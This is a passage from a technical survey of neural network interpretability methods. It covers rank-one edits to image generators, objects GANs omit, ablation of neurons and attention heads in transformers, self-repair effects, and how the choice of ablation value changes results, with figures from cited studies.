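| Dome to spire | All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 |
| Dome to tree | Low-rank edit | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Dome to tree | All weights | 10.2% | 0.31 |

The low-rank edits changed more of the domes and less of everything else. Trees were harder than spires, perhaps because trees on towers are unlike anything in the training images. Raters found unmodified images more realistic than the spire edits 63.8% of the time.

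The effect on faces was weaker. An edit meant to add open-mouth smiles raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4% to 84.4%. Several other methods raised it further, but most changed the rest of the face much more.

Another test compared this method with unit ablation. The church generator sometimes draws text resembling the watermarks on stock photographs. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten images and found the 60 units whose activity correlated most with it. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

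| Intervention | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| Ablating 30 units | 0 | 6 |
| Ablating 60 units | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 60 units also distorted other parts of the images, while the rank-one edit left them mostly unchanged. The edit's target value came from a single image in which ablating 30 units had removed the watermark, yet the edit generalised better than that ablation. This suggests that a combination of channels separates watermarks from other content better than any set of whole units does. Ablating a unit removes everything it contributes, whereas a rank-one edit mainly changes how the layer responds to one kind of input.

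The last experiment changed a relationship between distant objects. In a Progressive GAN that generates kitchens, adding a bright window to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tables. Bau and colleagues used 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, and searched for a rank-one edit to one layer that would swap bright and dim reflections. In the edited generator, adding windows made the reflections weaker. This shows that the layer can control the relationship, but not that the original rule is stored there. The same problem affects later work on editing facts in transformers.

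Researchers have since applied rank-one edits to image classifiers. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels. The edit associates the wooden-wheel features with the activations that normally represent a car. The same mathematics works for networks that produce images and networks that produce labels, because it needs only a layer with weights and a set of typical inputs.

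### Objects the generator leaves out

All these methods study what a generator draws or can be made to draw. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) instead looked for objects that a generator leaves out. They ran a segmenter on 10,000 real images and 10,000 generated ones and compared how many pixels belonged to each of 336 object classes. People, cars and fences covered fewer pixels in the output of a Progressive GAN trained on churches than in the training photographs. A bedroom generator drew too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

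To summarise the differences in one number, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts for each class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t describe how these counts vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Among generators trained on bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, an older design, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so sampling error can't explain the generators' larger distances.

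A low pixel count could mean that the generator draws people so badly that the segmenter misses them. To check, Bau and colleagues looked for the closest images the generator could make to photographs that contained people. Searching for a latent vector works poorly in a deep generator, so they searched for activations r at an intermediate layer instead. As before, f is the part of the generator after that layer.

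The generator makes each image by passing some r to f, so f can draw anything the whole generator can. If no r produces a person, no latent vector can either. The reverse doesn't follow, because some values of r may never arise from any latent vector.

They first trained a network to estimate the latent vector from a photograph. Then they adjusted the activations of the early layers by small amounts δᵢ to minimise

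difference(photograph, f(r)) + λ Σ‖δᵢ‖²

where the second term keeps r close to activations that the early layers would normally produce. On images that the generator had made itself, the method gave nearly perfect reconstructions. On real photographs, it often reproduced the scene but left out large human figures and the parallel lines of fences. The missing objects weren't blurred or distorted. The generator drew the scene as if they had never been there.

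The search doesn't prove that the generator can't draw these objects, because it might miss a suitable r and the penalty discourages unusual ones. But the object statistics and the reconstructions point to the same omissions. Even if the segmenter overlooks badly drawn people, that can't explain why no people are visible in the reconstructions. The training objective is a likely reason for the omissions. Many real photographs of churches contain no people, so a generated church without people can still pass as real, while a badly drawn person would make the image easier to identify as fake.

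Dissection can't find such omissions because it compares units with objects in the generator's own images. If no generated image contains a person, there are no person pixels, and every unit has an IoU of zero with "person". The researcher sees only that no unit has that label, which would also happen if the generator drew people well but used many units to do so, none of which matched people closely.

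The average causal effect (ACE) is undefined for a class the generator never draws, because its formula divides by how much of that class normally appears. Inserting a person would also require an "on" level for each unit, which the 2018 method takes from places where the generator already draws the object. Dissecting a classifier avoids this difficulty because its test photographs contain people whether or not it has a unit for them.

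### Newer GANs and diffusion models

Results for one generator may not hold even for its direct successor. De Mitri and colleagues explain that coarse features in StyleGAN2 control whether finer details appear, but the positions of those details are partly fixed to pixel coordinates. StyleGAN3 has redesigned layers that make fine details move with the coarse features beneath them. A channel that seems to control the position of hair strands in StyleGAN2 may therefore have a different role in StyleGAN3, so researchers would need to repeat the measurements.

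Diffusion models differ more, because they start with random noise and run a denoising network many times, removing some of the noise at each step. Comparing object statistics should work without changes, since it requires only real and generated images. The impossibility theorem also applies, because the starting noise consists of independent random numbers.

Other methods would need adapting. A unit in the denoising network takes a new value at every step, so a researcher has to decide when to ablate it, and an early ablation changes the input to all the later steps. A rank-one edit would affect every step that uses the edited weights, including steps where the original rule may have been harmless.

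Inverting a photograph would also reveal less if the researcher searched only the last few steps. Given a photograph with a little noise added, those steps could probably recover almost any object, including one the model never draws when it starts from pure noise. To find objects the model omits, the researcher would have to start the search at an earlier, noisier stage, where a particular photograph is harder to reconstruct.

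## Ablating heads and neurons in transformers

When Bau and colleagues ablated tree units, trees were visibly missing from the generated images. Ablating part of a language model changes its next-token probabilities, so a researcher has to choose which text to measure the change on and what to compare it with.

### How to build an ablation experiment

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a typical design to look for components that models use for stories. They used 13,530 short texts that a model had rated for "narrativity", the average of three scores from 1 to 5 for a text's characters, its sequence of events and the world it describes. They ran three other models on these texts and selected the neurons whose average activation on a text had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with its narrativity. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4,157 neurons,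 or 0.9% of the total, met this threshold.

They then ablated the whole set and measured how much the loss rose on each text x:

ΔL(x) = L(x, with the set ablated) − L(x)

If the neurons matter for stories in particular, ΔL should be larger for texts with higher narrativity. The correlation between ΔL and narrativity was 0.65 in Llama and Gemma-2-2B, and 0.84 in GPT-2.

Liu and colleagues measured these correlations on 394 other human-rated texts. Using separate texts helps exclude neurons that were selected by chance or because of a quirk in the ratings. This risk is greatest when the selection uses few texts. With only 20, more than 1% of neurons would reach a correlation of 0.5 by chance, which is about 5,000 neurons in Llama. But both sets of texts came from the same collection. Texts from a different collection would have provided a stricter test, as the misleading labels in BERT showed.

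They also ablated ten random sets of the same size, for which the correlation was close to zero. This rules out the possibility that removing any 4,157 neurons harms predictions on stories more than on other text, for example because stories are harder to predict. But this control has the same weakness as the comparison with random units in the GAN artifact test, since the selected neurons are by definition more active on stories. A better control would be to ablate neurons that respond to past-tense verbs and are just as active on stories.

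A third control is to test the ablated model on an unrelated task, which can reveal general damage. Liu and colleagues used elementary science questions as the unrelated task and compared the results with the models' accuracy at choosing the right ending to a story. Relative to random ablation, removing the narrative neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on English story endings by 1.3 percentage points and raised Llama's by 0.3. Neither model did worse on the science questions. Since removing the neurons hardly affected accuracy on story endings either, the science results provide little evidence about how specialised the neurons are.

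Ablating the neurons had a clearer effect on writing. The three scores for the models' stories fell by 0.39 to 0.78 points, compared with about 0.1 or less for random sets. Ablating features from sparse autoencoders had a larger effect. The neurons therefore contribute to how the models predict and write stories, but there is little evidence that the models need them to understand stories.

### Pruning attention heads

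Some of the first ablations in transformers tested how many attention heads a model could lose. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed each of the 96 encoder heads in a translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals had a statistically significant effect on translation quality, and four of those improved it.

Removing single heads had small effects, but removing enough of them together hurt performance. When Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of their estimated importance, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped noticeably. Many layers worked almost as well with one head as with 16. But leaving only one head in the last layer that connects the translation to the source sentence lowered BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, by more than 13 points.

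In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each head an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model this way lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. The heads that remained longest mostly had recognisable functions, such as taking information from the neighbouring token or from a grammatically related word. Because the model kept training while the gates closed, the remaining heads could learn to do some of what the removed heads had done. The result shows that ten encoder heads can be enough, but the original model may have used many more.

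Whether heads or MLP neurons matter more depends on the behaviour. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), small models learned English alongside or after one of 15 other languages. A preceding sentence in the other language affected how well the models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical English. Issam and colleagues attribute this effect to attention units in the late layers, not to MLP units. This is plausible because MLP blocks can't bring in information from the earlier sentence.

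### MLP neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed an account of what MLP neurons do in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The MLP formula can be written as a sum over neurons:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ max(0, x·kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ + b₂

Geva and colleagues call neuron i's input weights kᵢ a "key", which matches patterns in the text, and its output weights vᵢ a "value", which promotes certain tokens. Multiplying vᵢ by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it promotes.

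To test the account, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and asked experts to look for patterns in the 25 text beginnings that most activated each one. The experts found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were often superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes", while the upper layers had more neurons that responded to topics, such as television shows.

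The evidence for the values was weaker. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues checked whether the token it promoted most was the next token in the text that activated it most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and the match rate rose to only about 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of more than 250,000 tokens, but most neurons still showed no simple link between the text that activated them and the token they promoted most.

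A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron, so explaining one word by one neuron would usually be incomplete. These findings come from activations and weights, without an ablation to show which neurons the model depends on.

### Do some neurons store facts?

If MLP neurons are memories, a few of them might hold a particular fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, 2022) looked for such neurons in BERT using incomplete sentences like "The capital of Ireland is ___".

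"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" estimates each neuron's contribution by raising its activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and adding up the effects on the probability of the right answer. A neuron that scores highly on one sentence might be responding to the wording rather than the fact, so the paper keeps only neurons that score highly on many phrasings of the same fact. This leaves about four neurons per fact.

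Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for their high activation had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that the selected neurons influence the answer, but it doesn't show that they store knowledge, because neurons that only make a particular word more likely could produce the same results.

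In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the stronger claim by applying the same method to grammar, for example to whether a singular or plural noun should follow "this" or "these". The method found neurons for grammatical agreement too, although agreement isn't a fact about the world. Changing these neurons shifted the probabilities of the words, but often not enough to change which word was most likely.

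Niu and colleagues also argued that a model should apply an edited fact when a question reverses the relation or uses a synonym. Edits inspired by the knowledge-neuron idea often failed these tests. The researchers concluded that the idea is "at best, an oversimplification", and that MLP weights hold complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge. Their results are consistent with the 29% drop that Dai and colleagues measured, but show that a similar drop can also occur when there is no fact to remove.

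### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have large effects even though they promote no particular word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied two kinds in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The first, entropy neurons, have large output weights in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. They work through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes each token's score, or logit. If a neuron adds a long vector in one of these directions, the normalisation shrinks everything else in the residual stream, and the logits move closer together.

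For example, suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, so their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron halves both logits, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by replacing the neurons' activations with their averages, once normally and once with the final normalisation fixed at its original scale. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect.

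Token frequency neurons, the second kind, raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, which moves the prediction towards or away from frequent words. Ablating either kind can change the loss on texts about many subjects, so a researcher who measured the loss only on chemistry texts might mistake such a neuron for a chemistry neuron.

### Neurons for forced moves in Sudoku

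Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, report an ablation with a much stronger control. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles written as sequences of moves. Each move is one token that places a digit in a cell, so there are 81 × 9 = 729 move tokens. The trained model solved 97.5% of held-out puzzles.

Kniazev and Fijalkow studied how the model handles naked singles, which are Sudoku cells where the digits in the row, column and 3×3 box leave only one possibility.

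Attention heads in the middle layers help exclude illegal digits. Several of these heads take information mainly from one part of the board, such as the central box, and help exclude illegal digits there. Replacing the output of one such head with its average raised the logits of illegal placements in its region by 0.94 to 1.69, depending on the head, while the logits in a comparison region of the same type fell slightly.

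Before the last MLP block, the correct digit already has the highest logit of the nine for its cell in 98.8% of cases, but the model still has to choose which cell to fill. To find neurons involved in this step, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared each neuron's average activation when a given cell had one possible digit with its highest average for any other number of possibilities. The last block has 3,456 neurons, giving about 280,000 cell-neuron pairs. The difference was near zero for almost all of them, but it was clearly larger for 91 neurons. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and ten had two.

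The output weights of these neurons raise the logits of all nine digits for their cell almost equally, by about 3.0 (presumably per unit of activation, since the calculation uses only the weights), and hardly affect other cells. This boost lifts the correct digit above the placements for other cells but doesn't change its lead over the other eight digits, so the neurons don't choose the digit.

Kniazev and Fijalkow ran the ablation on 1,000 held-out boards with two forced cells. On each board, they found the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill and set each neuron to its average activation.

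| Placement | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct digit in the ablated cell | −11.4 | −0.59 |
| Correct digit in the other forced cell | +0.66 | not reported |

A fall of 11.4 in a placement's logit divides its odds by about 89,000 relative to any token whose logit stays the same. If the ablation had damaged the model in general, or its handling of all forced moves, the other cell's logit should have fallen too. The two placements are the same kind of move on the same board and differ in little besides the cell. A comparison with random neurons or an unrelated task couldn't have shown whether the ablated neurons were specific to one cell or involved in forced moves in general.

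The experiment doesn't show how much the model depends on these neurons. After the ablation, most of the lost probability could move to the other forced cell, which was also a correct move. On a board with only one forced cell, the model might still fill it without the neuron. The neurons also don't explain the moves that require other deductions or a guess. The board has only 81 cells, so the model has more than enough neurons for each cell to have its own, whereas a general language model has to represent far more than 81 concepts.

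### When ablating neurons appears to help

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) got much less consistent results for neurons that distinguish who did what to whom. For example, in "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the Agent and the park is the Location. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text, then tested whether the models could mark the answer to questions like "Who took a walk?"

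They found neurons whose activations helped separate the roles, set those neurons' weights to zero, and trained each model further on the questions. The table shows the effect on F1 of doing this with the Agent neurons.

| Model size (transformer weights) | Change on Agent questions | Change on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 points | −1.0 |
| 3.2 million | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 | −0.2 |
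| 56.7 million | +14.4 | +5.8 |

Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that in larger models the Agent neurons interfere with the task, so removing them helps. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the largest model's overall F1 rose from only 5.4% to 11.2%, compared with 65.8% on the full validation set after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing its neurons for Time, Location or Manner also raised the overall score, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. If the run without an ablation happened to go badly, every ablation would appear to help.

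Training after the ablation also changes what the test measures. Other neurons can learn to do what the ablated ones did, so a small loss shows only that the model could learn the task without them.

The paper's follow-up on two existing families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, avoided several of these problems. Griffiths and Musolesi trained only a small output layer on the questions, ablated the neurons afterwards, and repeated everything with five random seeds. Ablating random neurons changed the score by at most 0.4 points. Removing the Agent neurons lowered the score by 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 but only 0.8 in the larger one. In Pythia, removing them lowered the score by 8.3 points in the smallest model and raised it by 0.5 in the largest, but that gain was well within the variation between seeds. The Agent neurons seem to matter less in larger models, but there is no good evidence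 that removing them helps.

### How five neurons can stop a model from writing

A large loss of performance can be just as hard to interpret. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that accepts images and text, to describe photographs of ten kinds of object. They then ablated neurons in order of activation size, starting with the largest.

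Ablating five MLP neurons in the language part of the model stopped it from producing meaningful text. On photographs of dogs, its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. Ablating five random neurons had a negligible effect. Zeroing four entries in the vectors that MLP blocks add to the residual stream also stopped the model from producing meaningful text.

Removing the five neurons left the model unable to write at all, whether the input was a photograph of a dog, a cup or a train, or only text. A researcher who had tested only photographs of dogs might have decided that these neurons were for describing dogs. The neurons would have passed two of the usual controls, since removing them had a huge effect on new photographs and removing random neurons did not.

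The kind of error can be more informative than its size. Lu and colleagues had to ablate 17% to 30% of the units in the part of LLaVA that processes images before its descriptions stopped matching the photographs. The descriptions were still fluent, so the loss was more specific to vision.

A second model, InstructBLIP, was less fragile. Its collapse required ablating at least 1,200 neurons, and more than 10,000 for photographs of trains. The LLaVA result still means that even a large drop on one task can't establish that the ablated neurons are specialised for it.

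### Testing each set of neurons on other tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated neurons chosen for one task and measured the effect on every other task. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

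Every example came in two versions with different correct answers. In one task, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each neuron, Han and colleagues estimated how much it contributes to the choice:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how quickly the model's preference for the original answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2, the attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds to plurals but doesn't influence the verb has a gradient near zero, so its attribution is low. The attribution is a linear approximation to the effect of swapping the activation, and computing it is much faster than testing every neuron separately.

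They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and ran the model on another, replacing those neurons' activations with their values on the alternative version. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points if they didn't. (The averages over the six models were 23.5 and 2.7.)

Each domain served as a control for the others, so neither general damage nor differences in difficulty can explain this pattern. If physical reasoning were more fragile than language, ablating language neurons would have damaged it as well, but doing so lowered accuracy in other domains by less than 0.5 points. The result was least certain for social reasoning, where ablation lowered accuracy by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

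Tasks in one domain may share neurons for functions other than reasoning. For example, many of the formal tasks have numbers as answers, so neurons that help to write numbers could account for some of the overlap. Han and colleagues controlled for similarity in the meaning of the prompts, but this does not control for similarity in the answers.

The size of the effect also depended heavily on the replacement value. Han and colleagues compared three kinds of ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

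| Domain of the ablated neurons | Value from the alternative version | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage was greater within the domain in every case, so the evidence for specialisation doesn't depend on one method. But replacing a neuron's value with one from the alternative version pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while replacing it with an average mostly removes information. With average values, accuracy within the domain fell by at most eight points. Neurons that can push a model towards wrong answers on a task may therefore not be necessary for it, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information or later layers compensate for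 the loss.

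## Redundant units and the tests of necessity and sufficiency

The neurons that Han and colleagues ablated may have been partly redundant, with other neurons carrying the same information. If such duplication is common, a researcher who ablates one unit at a time will overlook units that matter.

### Why removing one unit can change nothing

Suppose an output y depends on two units, a and b:

y = min(1, a + b)

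When a and b are both 1, y = min(1, a + b) = 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves y at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although y depends entirely on the pair.

A group of units is necessary for an output if removing the group changes the output. It is sufficient within certain layers if removing all the other units in those layers leaves the output unchanged. In this example, each unit is sufficient and neither is necessary by itself, but the pair is necessary.

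Gradients also fail to detect redundant units. At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, so a small change in either unit leaves y at 1, and both gradients are zero.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough to produce it, as when two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would have broken it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests of single components systematically miss causes of this kind. Researchers may have to search over sets of components instead, though searching every set is not feasible for large models.

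Sometimes a researcher can remove what redundant units have in common. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with specially designed logical units, one of which separates function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit's output changed the model's predictions negligibly, by less than 0.001 nats. But many units carried the same distinction along a shared direction, and removing that direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. The unit's activity was therefore good evidence that the model used the distinction, even though the model could do without the unit. The architecture is unusual, so the result doesn't show how common such sharing is in ordinary transformers.

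### Self-repair in language models

In the example above, both units are already active before the ablation. An ablation can also have no measured effect because other components change their output afterward, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the most likely token, with all other layers' outputs held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers recompute.

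For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. This was unexpected, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was a middle one, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

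A simple model shows why a null result can't distinguish these responses. Let u be the information in the prompt, let a component's normal output be x = u, and let the final output be

y = x + f

where f is the response of a later component. If f = −x, the later component always cancels the earlier one, and y is 0 with or without the ablation. If f is 0 in the normal run but becomes u when x is missing, y is u in both cases. Ablating x changes nothing in either network, but in the first x never affects the output, while in the second it normally produces all of it.

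Earlier researchers had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

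Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation, which entropy neurons also act through. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

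Another part came from MLP neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, which looks as if the neuron had repaired the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers moved these neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the partner statement and 0 is halfway between. They proposed that a later component r contributes

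E(λ) = own + γλ

to the right answer, where "own" and γ are constants for that component. If own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component lowers the score by 1.5 in the normal run and raises it by 0.5 at λ = 0. Someone who saw only these two points might think that a backup had switched on, although the same straight line describes both.

Of the 81 later components the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ±½ fairly well. This is evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the signal falls below some level. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, and the lines hold only within the normal range of the core neurons. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's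 rough figure for heads. The balance of mechanisms may therefore depend on the component and the task.

A researcher can look for hidden components by ablating the obvious ones first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, in which earlier work had identified three main attention heads for copying a name and eight backups. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were ablated scored 0.94. The method requires knowing which heads to ablate first.

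### Why the type of ablation matters

All these results also depend on the value that replaces a component's original activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. The mean may not be neutral either. If a neuron is always near 0 or near 10, its mean could be 5, a value it never takes. Resample ablation uses a value the neuron does take, but that value may conflict with the network's other activations. For example, a model processing text about Paris might have one component set as if the text were about Tokyo.

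In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two ways that ablation does damage. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that no input would produce. A researcher who wants to know what a component contributes is interested in deletion, but an ablation measures both.

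To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction on input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The value a\* is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. Resample ablation draws its values independently of the input, so its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. Since all four methods remove all of the component's information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

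They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The table gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median head or MLP block. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

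| Method | Optimal damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked most important.

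Optimal ablation can make a component appear to do nothing if it sends the same signal on every prompt in the test, because the best constant reproduces that signal. That result is right for a researcher studying what distinguishes one prompt from another, but misleading for one who wants to know what the model needs in order to do the task at all.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the gap. These activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12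 between questions, so zero was far outside their usual range. The answers depended on a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that the neurons held information about any particular capital.

### Finding groups of neurons that work together

To find groups worth testing, Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They call these groups communities.

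They started with 10 million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, and added about half a million examples of particular behaviours. For each prompt x, they found the model's most likely next token ŷ and scored every MLP neuron at the last position:

attribution = |h × ∂log p(ŷ | x)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation. The score resembles the attribution Han and colleagues used, but it compares the activation with zero instead of with its value on an alternative prompt. Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

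To check the score, Shilov and colleagues applied it to arithmetic prompts, for which another study had already identified the relevant neurons in layer 18. The 40 highest-scoring neurons included 17 of the 28 known ones for ordinary addition and 14 of 15 for calculations with weekdays. The score is useful, but it could miss neurons whose gradients are near zero because other neurons do the same job.

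Shilov and colleagues then built a graph in which each neuron is a node. They connected two neurons if both were among the top-scoring neurons on at least five of the same prompts, and if the number of shared prompts was at least eight standard deviations above what chance would predict. For example, if two neurons each score that highly on 1% of 10 million prompts, chance predicts about 1,000 shared prompts, with a standard deviation of about 30, so a connection requires roughly 1,250. The strength of each connection was the excess over chance, measured in standard deviations.

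They then divided the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, which finds groups of nodes with strong connections to each other. Raising the algorithm's resolution setting, γ, produces smaller groups because the connections within each group must be stronger on average. No single resolution suited every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons. They removed 17 "always on" neurons that were among the top-scoring neurons for more than 20% of prompts.

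### Testing a community

Shilov and colleagues tested each community C on another 10 million prompts by comparing the model's normal next-token distribution, p, with its distribution after an intervention, q. They measured the difference by KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token)/q(token)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the model was certain of a token and the intervention lowers its probability to 50%, the KL divergence is about 0.7. If the probability falls only to 82%, it is about 0.2.

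A community may span many layers but matter in only some of them, so each test applies to a set S of its layers. All three tests set neurons to zero at the last position:

Nec = KL(p‖p without the community's neurons in S)

Suff = KL(p‖p with only the community and the always-on neurons kept in S)

LayerNec = KL(p‖p with only the always-on neurons kept in S)

The community passes the tests on a prompt if Nec and LayerNec are at least 0.7 and Suff is at most 0.2. The layer-necessity test rules out trivial sufficiency, because if the model could predict the next token without any of the MLP neurons in S, keeping any five of them would also preserve the prediction.

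These thresholds define a limited form of sufficiency, because the attention heads and all other layers keep working. Arora and colleagues use a similar pair of tests for circuits and call the two properties faithfulness and completeness.

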